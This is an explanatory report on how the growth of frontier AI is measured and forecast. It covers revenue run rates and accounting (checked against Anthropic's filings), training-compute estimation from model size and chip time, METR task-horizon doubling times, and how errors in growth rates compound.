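# Measuring and forecasting the growth of AI revenue, training compute and agent task horizons

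## Growth rates, doubling times and the three quantities

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Analysts mostly track its growth with three numbers: the revenue of the companies that build the models, the amount of computation used to train them, and the length of the tasks they can complete. Each has been multiplying from year to year rather than rising by a fixed amount. This makes them easy to misjudge, because a modest disagreement about the growth rate becomes a very large one about the level a few years later.

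Revenue is what customers pay to use the models. Most of the published figures are for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, and most are run-rate revenue. This is income over a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. A company that took in $2 billion in July has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it earned much less the year before. Recognized revenue is what a company books for a completed period under accounting rules. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, keeps a public record of both kinds. According to its *AI Companies Documentation* (2025), the compilers label each entry by type of figure and by whether it came from the company or the press, and grade how far they trust it. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion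 in August 2026.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Developers raise the total by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020.

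The task horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests what AI models can do. It applies to AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a job in many steps. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the agents on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that would take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which calls the measure the "time horizon", notes that it is often misread as the time the agent itself spends working. When the agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the human.

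Analysts read the three together because they plausibly drive one another. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and compute makes better AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its forecast on one link of that loop. It assumes that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so a slowdown in OpenAI's computing plans delays every later milestone. But similar growth rates are weak evidence of causation. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls it "a bit suspicious" that horizons, revenue and effective compute (training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms) were all growing about tenfold a year, though it favours coincidence as the explanation.

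### Growth factors and doubling times

The growth factor, g, is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Tripling is a growth factor of 3, written 3× a year. The doubling time, d, is how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate, here in months. Either number gives the other. A quantity that doubles every d months goes through 12/d doublings in a year, so

g = 2^(12/d)

and, taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging,

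d = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. With a 7-month doubling time, a year holds 12/7 = 1.71 doublings, and 2^1.71 is about 3.3. With 3.6 months, a year holds 3.33 doublings, and the growth factor is about 10. Going the other way, training compute at 5× a year has a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months.

Epoch AI's dashboard offers a third unit, orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor. One OOM is a factor of ten.

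| Doubling time | Growth factor | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | 0.3 |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 0.5 |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.7 |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 1.0 |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor rather than doubling it. A quantity that goes from doubling every 7 months to doubling every 3.5 months goes from growing 3.3× a year to nearly 11×. "Twice as fast" is therefore ambiguous for exponential growth, and most writers on AI trends use it to mean that the doubling time has halved. Percentages are also easy to misread, since growth of 100% a year is a doubling and growth of 200% is a tripling.

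Readings rarely come exactly a year apart, so analysts usually have to annualize growth. If a quantity multiplies by r in m months, its annual growth factor is r^(12/m). You and Bye report that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5× between the start of 2026 and August. Over roughly seven and a half months, that works out at 7.5× a year. Revenue would grow by that much in 2026 only if the pace held through December.

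### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts, so exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward, and the early values are too small to see. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper, gives 50% horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (OpenAI, 2025). On an ordinary chart ten centimetres tall with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit 0.03 millimetres above the axis.

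A logarithmic axis makes equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1 minute to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 minutes to 100. A quantity that starts at A and grows by a factor g each year stands at A × g^t after t years, and the logarithm of that is

log A + t × log g

which is the equation of a straight line. Its height at the start depends on A and its slope is log g, so a steeper line means a larger growth factor. If the points bend away from the line, the growth factor is changing: upward when the doubling time is shrinking, downward when growth is slowing.

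Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time with a log-linear fit, which uses every model. They took the logarithm of each model's horizon, plotted it against release date, and fitted the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical errors. Because the errors are in logarithms, being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a horizon of seconds as for one of hours. The slope of the line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. A rate can also be calculated from just two points on the chart. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon doubled 11.7 times in roughly six years, or about once every six months, but this estimate depends entirely on two models, and o3 lies above the long-run trend.

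The method assumes that the growth factor was constant over the whole period. It fits a line and gives a single doubling time even if the factor changed halfway through, so the result depends a good deal on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised task set, reports a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These correspond to growth factors of 3.6×, 6.9× and 17× a year, all from one dataset.

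### How an error in the rate compounds

Suppose a model has a task horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. If horizons double every 7 months, they double 3.4 times in two years, and the model's horizon reaches 40 × 2^(24/7), or about 430 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, they double 6.7 times, and the horizon reaches about 4,000 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, so 430 hours is about two and a half months of work and 4,000 hours is about two years.

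| Months from now | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 1 |
| 6 | 72 hours | 127 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 | 131 hours | 403 hours | 3.1 |
| 18 | 238 hours | 1,280 hours | 5.4 |
| 24 | 431 hours | 4,064 hours | 9.4 |

The ratio between the two forecasts also grows exponentially, by a factor of about 3.1 a year. Early on, the difference is too small to detect. After six months the forecasts differ by a factor of 1.8, while the upper confidence limit of METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 2.3 times the estimate. A single new model therefore would not settle which path the trend is on, and by the time several models have settled it, the forecasts are far apart. Even the ±19% statistical interval around the original METR trend spreads the two-year forecast from about 330 hours to about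 840.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who now works at METR describes getting the growth rate wrong. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster raised the median guess to 24 in case the trend had sped up. In February Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and the forecaster raised the year-end guess to more than 100. Starting from five hours, doubling every 3.6 months for a year would have given about 50, so a faster rate accounts for much of the underestimate. The rest of the revision relied on a very noisy measurement, with a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours.

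An error in the level of the horizons affects forecasts less than an error in their growth rate. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the trend line without changing its slope, and every milestone arrives later by the same amount. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizons are too high by that factor, which is 1.2 doublings, milestones arrive about eight months later at the 7-month doubling time and about four months later at the 3.6-month one. Kwa and colleagues also have more confidence in their slope than in any one model's horizon, since an unusually easy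 set of tasks raises every model's measured horizon. However, an error that gets worse as tasks get longer does change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises one possible cause that the public data cannot rule out, which is that METR may have had stronger people attempting the harder tasks.

### Measurement, continuation and meaning

Arguments about these trends often confuse three questions: whether the measurement is right, whether the trend will continue, and whether the quantity reflects what people care about. Good evidence on one may not answer the others. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is stable concerns measurement, and it would still hold if progress stopped next month.

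Task horizons get harder to measure as they grow. METR marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable on the task set it was using in spring 2026. It had measured human times for only 5 of that set's 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer, and the other times were estimates. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in METR's fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the models were also getting harder to measure.

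Even a perfect measurement of past growth would not show how long the trend can continue. You and Bye point out that if frontier AI revenue kept growing 3× a year, it would match the present size of the world economy in about six years. They do not regard that as a reasonable forecast, but use it to show that either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy. An older Epoch AI report, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, similarly recommended growth of 4–5× a year as a baseline, which forecasters should adjust for any reasons to expect bottlenecks or speed-ups. Those reasons have to come from outside the trend data, from the supply of chips and money or from changes in how developers train their models.

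Training compute is an input, and how much capability it produces depends on the methods developers use. Revenue reflects what customers find worth paying for, but it can rise because more people adopt a model that has not improved. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped. The task horizon seems the most direct measure of ability, but its meaning is also the most disputed. METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly drawn from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with records of work inside two AI companies, and finds that at 80% success the inferred horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too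 long for Google.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten and look the same on a logarithmic chart. The Planned Obsolescence post suggests that increases may become easier again for very long tasks, because a project that would take one person many months may consist of jobs of a few weeks each, which a team could divide up. If so, an agent that can manage 400-hour tasks may have most of the abilities it needs for 4,000-hour tasks, and the two forecasts in the table would differ less in practice than they do in hours.

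## How AI revenue is measured from company accounts and press reports

Most of the revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from journalists, who got them from unnamed people or from documents written for investors. Both companies were private for almost the whole period that the trend covers, and private companies in the United States rarely have to publish their accounts. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a public prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, ahead of selling shares on the stock market. Anyone can now compare the press reports about Anthropic's revenue with the company's own accounts.

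### Run rate, quarter and calendar year

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the usage fees customers paid over the last 28 days by 13, then adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) takes this definition from the second amendment to the prospectus. It matches one that Willison (2026) quoted in May from a financial columnist, who attributed it to an unnamed person. OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, according to The Information. Thirteen four-week periods make 364 days, and each has four weekends, so the result does not vary with the length of a month or the number of weekends in it.

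Calculating an annual run rate by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13 multiplies anything unusual about those weeks. If a customer spends an extra $100 million on one job during that period, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion, even if the job never recurs.

Calendar-year revenue is recognized revenue for January to December. In a slow-growing business this is close to the run rate, but in a fast-growing one the run rate is far higher, because the year's total includes the early months when sales were small. Suppose revenue grows smoothly by a factor g during the year and ends at a run rate of R. At a time t years before the end, the company was earning at a rate of R × g^(−t). Adding this up over the whole year gives revenue of

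R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

The year-end run rate is 1.09 times the year's revenue for a company growing 20% a year, 1.65 times for one that triples in a year, and 2.6 times for one that grows tenfold.

Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Its revenue for the calendar year was nearly $4.6 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), about half the year-end run rate. If the run rate had grown at a constant percentage rate, revenue would have been $3.6 billion. The actual total was higher because much of the growth came early. The run rate had reached $5 billion after seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $1.16 billion for the first six months of 2025, so three-quarters of the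 year's revenue still arrived in the second half.

Anthropic's revenue for calendar year 2025 was $4.6 billion, and its run rate at the end of that year was $9 billion. Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to compare one kind with the other. The run rate was about $81 billion in October 2026, 9× what it had been ten months earlier. Comparing that run rate with calendar-year revenue for 2025 instead gives growth of nearly 18×.

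### How Epoch AI builds its series

Epoch AI collects company disclosures and reports from outlets such as the Financial Times, The Wall Street Journal and CNBC, and converts them into annualized revenue figures. In a comparison of two AI companies, it notes that press reports may be wrong about the date as well as the amount. Date errors matter more for these companies than for slower-growing ones. If revenue is growing 7.5× a year, dating a figure one month too early or too late puts it about 18% off the trend.

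You and Bye add the two companies together:

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth factor since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× (annualized) |

Growth sped up in each period, but there were already signs that the 2026 pace might not last. The two companies reportedly stood at about $55 billion at the end of March, nearly double the figure three months earlier, and then took around four months to double again. Doubling every three months multiplies revenue by 16 in a year, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally, because the dates and amounts are too uncertain.

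The estimate combines the companies' revenue because Anthropic was catching up with a larger rival, OpenAI. When a business switches from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's revenue grows, but the industry's may not. A small company can grow quickly this way for as long as its rival has customers to lose. Epoch AI's earlier comparison, made to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI, fitted growth of about 10× a year to Anthropic and 3.4× to OpenAI. Neither rate is a good estimate for the industry. In the combined series, a customer who switches mostly cancels out, so the remaining growth comes from new customers or higher spending. The series leaves out Google and the smaller developers, so it does not quite cover the whole industry.

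Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion of the August total and OpenAI for a little over $40 billion. Anthropic's latest figure is the $81 billion for October 31. OpenAI's was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, which relays a Financial Times report on documents that OpenAI shared with its backers. A total above $100 billion for that September therefore combines the two companies, since neither had reached that level alone.

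### Checking the press against Anthropic's filings

On October 14 Anthropic told potential investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and Dina relayed the figure from the Financial Times the next day. Anthropic then published its full accounts for the quarter in an amended prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue as $16,956 million, which is within 1% of the figure in the press and 12.3 times the $1,382 million of a year earlier.

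These quarterly accounts are unaudited, as Rijo points out, so they are a weaker check than audited annual accounts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states on its cover that the prospectus is preliminary and may change, and that the SEC has not passed judgment on its accuracy. But a company that misstates its revenue in a registration statement can face claims from investors who relied on it, while an unnamed person talking to a reporter takes no comparable risk.

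The accounts also provide a check on earlier reports of the run rate. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the annual rate at roughly the middle of that quarter, which should be close to any run rate the press reported around then.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recognized revenue | Multiplied by four | Run rates for dates in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $19 billion around the start of March |
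| Second | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion in May |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | over $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September |

The first-quarter revenue comes from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The March run rate comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), the May run rate from Fortune (2026), and the July run rate from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Ehsan calculated the September figure from the second amendment.

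The figures match closely in all three quarters. This is good evidence that the people who leaked Anthropic's run rate reported it accurately, and that the company did not pick unusually strong weeks to annualize. It also gives some reason to trust the older press figures in Epoch AI's series, at least for Anthropic. Because Anthropic applied the same accounting rules to both columns, the match cannot show whether those rules suit the question.

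According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns in the filing that nobody outside the company has verified its run rate, that holidays can move the figure, and that it may include money from customers the company later finds to be breaking its usage policies. The company also warns that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

### Growth over different windows

Between the end of July and the end of September, Anthropic's reported run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion, which annualizes to (71/65)^6, or about 1.7×. In October it rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, which annualizes to (81/71)^12, or about 4.9×. The October rate is slightly faster than the two companies' combined growth in 2025, whereas someone who looked only at August and September would conclude that Anthropic's growth was slowing to that of a large, ordinary technology company.

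Neither conclusion is reliable. If the run rate rose by $10 billion purely because of usage, customers spent only about $770 million more over four weeks than in the previous window. Annualizing a single month's growth raises the monthly factor to the twelfth power, which also magnifies any error in it. Even if both figures are correct to the nearest billion, rounding alone means the October factor could be anywhere from about 4.1× to 5.7×. The July figure is less certain, because the source said only that the run rate had topped $65 billion. If it was $67 billion, annualized growth over the next two months falls from 1.7× to 1.4×. Summer holidays may also have reduced usage in August, and some of October's rise could be a recovery from that.

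| Window | Change in Anthropic's revenue | Annualized growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| End of July to end of September | $65 billion to $71 billion, run rate | 1.7× |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion, run rate | 4.9× |
| End of July to end of October | $65 billion to $81 billion, run rate | 2.4× |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, recognized | 4.6× |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion, recognized | 12.3× |
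| End of 2025 to end of October 2026 | $9 billion to $81 billion, run rate | 14× |

Growth measured over a longer window is less noisy but slower to reflect a change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Annualized, growth fell from about 35× to 4.6×. The year-on-year factor of 12.3× hides this slowdown because it still includes the spring surge.

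A slowdown can also reverse. Using data that ended before the 2026 surge, Epoch AI found weak evidence that after July 2025 Anthropic's growth had fallen to 7× a year. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. The three-month figure of 2.4× probably describes the recent pace better than either 1.7× or 4.9×, but a quarter or two of data is too little to conclude that the long-run trend has ended.

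### Gross and net booking

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion, but the company's own figure was $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the gap to how the two companies count sales made through cloud providers, which rent out computing power and also resell AI models.

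Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the provider's $20 as an expense, which is called gross booking. On certain partner sales, OpenAI books only the $80 it receives, which is called net booking. Both companies end up with $80. Mills reports that both methods comply with US accounting rules, and that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

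According to the people Mills spoke to, the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a like-for-like comparison. The Financial Times, as relayed by Hürriyet Daily News, wrote that OpenAI was bringing in $20 billion less than investors had been led to believe. On either account, the restated number did not belong in a series of net figures. Placing it after August's figure of about $40 billion would make revenue appear to jump by about 75% in little more than a month.

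The combined series has a milder form of the same problem because it adds Anthropic's gross figure to OpenAI's net one. At the end of September that sum was about $121 billion. With both companies on a gross basis, it would have been about $141 billion, or 17% more, a difference equal to about four weeks of growth at 7.5× a year. The accounting basis matters a good deal when comparing the companies' sizes, since Anthropic leads by $21 billion on the published figures and by about $1 billion on the gross ones. It affects the growth rate much less, provided that the share of sales going through cloud providers stays fairly steady. Even if that share doubled from 20% to 40% in a year when customers' total spending also doubled, net revenue in the example above would grow 1.9×, against 2× for gross revenue.

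### Double counting and circular deals

Adding up the revenue of more companies in the industry creates another error, because companies in a supply chain each book some of the same money. If a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool, the tool's maker might pay Anthropic $60 for the underlying model, and Anthropic might pay a cloud provider $30 for computing. The three companies would report $190 of revenue between them, although the programmer spent only $100.

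The two-company series mostly avoids double counting, since OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors and neither is known to be a large customer of the other. A total that includes application makers, model developers, cloud providers and chip makers counts some revenue more than once. Exponential View, a technology research publication, removed the overlaps and estimated the revenue of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion a year as of June 2026. You and Bye use this estimate to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of the frontier AI market. They add that every other company dedicated to developing models had a run rate below $1 billion when last reported.

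Cloud revenue can also come from the cloud company's own investments. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If an investor puts $10 billion into a developer and the developer spends it on the investor's cloud service, the cloud business reports $10 billion of new revenue even though no outside customer has paid for AI. Ehsan points out that some of what Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic comes back as cloud spending, so it is hard to tell how much of their cloud demand would exist otherwise. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone is about $121 billion, according to Rijo.

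This kind of circle inflates the cloud providers' revenue but does not directly inflate Anthropic's, because computing power is a cost for Anthropic. For that to happen, the investors would also have to buy Claude, and PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, does describe Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest equity investors and its largest "revenue counterparties". How much this distorts the measurement depends on who ultimately pays. If a hospital uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon passes on the payment, the demand is the hospital's. But an investor's purchase of Claude for its own staff is weaker evidence that the product is worth the price, because the investor has a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

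A single revenue total does not separate the two cases, but the customer counts in the filing help a little. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from more than 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. That is too many customers for all of them to be investors in the company, though the counts do not show how much of the total comes from the largest few.

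### Usefulness, costs and profit

Customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month by August 2026. You and Bye treat this revenue as a real-world measure of how useful the models are. It has an advantage over test scores because a business that pays has some reason to think the models are worth the money. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means roughly that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. New customers therefore cannot explain most of the growth.

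It is harder to tell how much of the growth comes from better models rather than wider adoption. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge may have come from coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare it with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, after which its growth slowed to 3× in 2024. If revenue tends to jump when a model becomes good enough for a new kind of work and then grows more slowly as customers adopt it, a year of fast revenue growth is weak evidence of how fast the models are improving.

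Revenue also excludes benefits that customers do not pay for. When a developer cuts its prices, the same work brings in less money. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have risen about 52% rather than 47%. People who use a free version add nothing to revenue, however much they benefit from it. In August 2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users and OpenAI had a run rate of $13 billion, or less than $19 a year per weekly user, even including revenue from businesses.

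The largest omission from revenue figures is cost. A company can raise its revenue by selling computing power for less than it paid, and the revenue figure alone would not show the loss. OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2025 was reportedly going to exceed $15 billion, more than its revenue run rate that August. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 topped $8 billion, on revenue of less than $5 billion.

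By 2026 Anthropic was close to covering its costs, but whether it made a profit depends on the definition. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power that it had to buy at short notice and at high prices, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding the donation charges and the shares it gives to staff, it reports an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion for the third quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but almost all of that came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which have little to do with whether selling AI is profitable.

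Spending on computing is more informative. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion for the third quarter. The company therefore earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar of that expense, down from $2.08 in the second quarter, even though revenue grew by almost half. The expense covers more than answering customers' requests, so the ratio is not a profit margin on sales.

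Future costs do not appear in revenue either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is more than $100 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion.

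## How training compute is measured from chips and model details

Anthropic and its rivals rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a particular model, so researchers estimate it. One method counts the operations that the model's design requires, and the other counts the operations that the chips performed during training. The European Commission (2025) accepts both in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. Meta published the inputs to both for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, so anyone can check whether the two methods agree.

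### Counting operations

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Learning from the token takes a second pass, backward through the model, to find how each parameter contributed to the error. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the backward pass needs two calculations at each layer, each about as large as the forward one. One works out how to change the layer's own parameters, and the other works out how much error to pass back to the layer before. That adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six, so

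training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. NVIDIA, which makes the chips Meta used, counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for training this model on a sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is 2.65 trillion per token, while the formula gives 2.43 trillion. Applied to all 15.6 trillion tokens, NVIDIA's count comes to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 9% more than the formula gives.

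A much larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for each one. Putting the total into the formula would overstate its training compute almost elevenfold.

### Counting chip time

The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

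Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Meta reports using 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B model. It used up to about 16,000 chips at once, so the total equals 78 days with all of them running. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta used to calculate its utilization, which ranged from 38% to 43%.

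- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 1.11 × 10^11 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed
- 1.10 × 10^26 × 0.38 to 0.43 = 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP

| Method for Llama 3.1 405B | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Operations, short formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations, including attention | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip time, with Meta's utilization | 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 |
| Chip time, assuming 30–50% utilization | 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 |

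The methods agree at roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip-time estimate may be a little high because the reported hours may include time lost to broken chips, software bugs and network faults, which repeatedly interrupted the run. The hours may also include the later stages of training, which the token count leaves out.

The agreement is a weaker check than it seems because Meta's utilization figure already relies on the first method. Engineers calculate utilization by counting the model's operations and dividing by the number the chips could have done at peak speed. The last row of the table is a fairer test, since it uses only the chip-hours and a typical range of utilization. Its estimates are still within about 45% of Meta's total.

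Outsiders often know less than this. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database, recommends counting operations where possible, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. The H100's peak speed is also twice as high in an 8-bit format, so wrongly assuming that format doubles the estimate. For MedBERT, a small medical model that was trained on one chip for a week, the unreported format and chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four.

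### Estimating compute for undisclosed models

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its chip-hours, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It collects scores for models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score on that benchmark. To check the curves, it leaves out some of the results and sees whether the estimate stays about the same. It combines the estimate with anything known about the chips the developer had.

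A developer with better data or algorithms will get a higher score from the same compute, so the method will overestimate how much compute it used. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For leading models from 2024, it used only those about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since they are already based on an assumed relationship between the two.

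Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be, and intends each range as a 90% interval:

| Grade | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | The developer reports the total, or all the inputs |
| Likely | 10× either way | Important details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31× either way | Chips and training time are mostly guesses |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is graded speculative. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports about the chips used and the training time. Taken literally, the grade allows anything from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a nearly thousandfold range. For Llama 3.1 405B, even the narrowest grade's range is too wide, since two methods of estimating its compute agree to within about 25%.

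Errors this large change an estimated annual growth rate by much less, because they are spread over several years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took 5 × 10^26, which implies growth of 4.2× a year. If the Grok 4 estimate is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.4× to 5.2×. A tenfold error widens that range to 2.7× to 6.6×. Fitting a trend to many models reduces the effect of random errors, but it would not help if the estimates for recent models, whose makers disclose the least, were all too high or all too low.

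### How the choice of models changes the rate

Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year is the trend among the five largest language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Its other widely quoted figure, 4.4× a year, is for notable models of all kinds since 2010. A model counts as notable if a highly cited paper describes it, it set a record on a recognized benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use it. Epoch AI's log-linear fit to 428 notable models now gives 4.7× a year, with an interval of 4.3× to 5.2×, so the quoted 4.4× is probably a little out of date.

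Individual models can lie far from the trend line even when the interval around its slope is narrow. In summer 2025, the notable models included an Earth-science model from Google DeepMind trained with about 10^22 FLOP and Grok 4, which used about 50,000 times as much. The trend describes the average notable model, so a forecast of the largest training runs needs a trend fitted to the largest models.

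In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI fitted the same database in several ways. Each period in the table ends in May 2024.

| Models | Start | Growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| All notable models | February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
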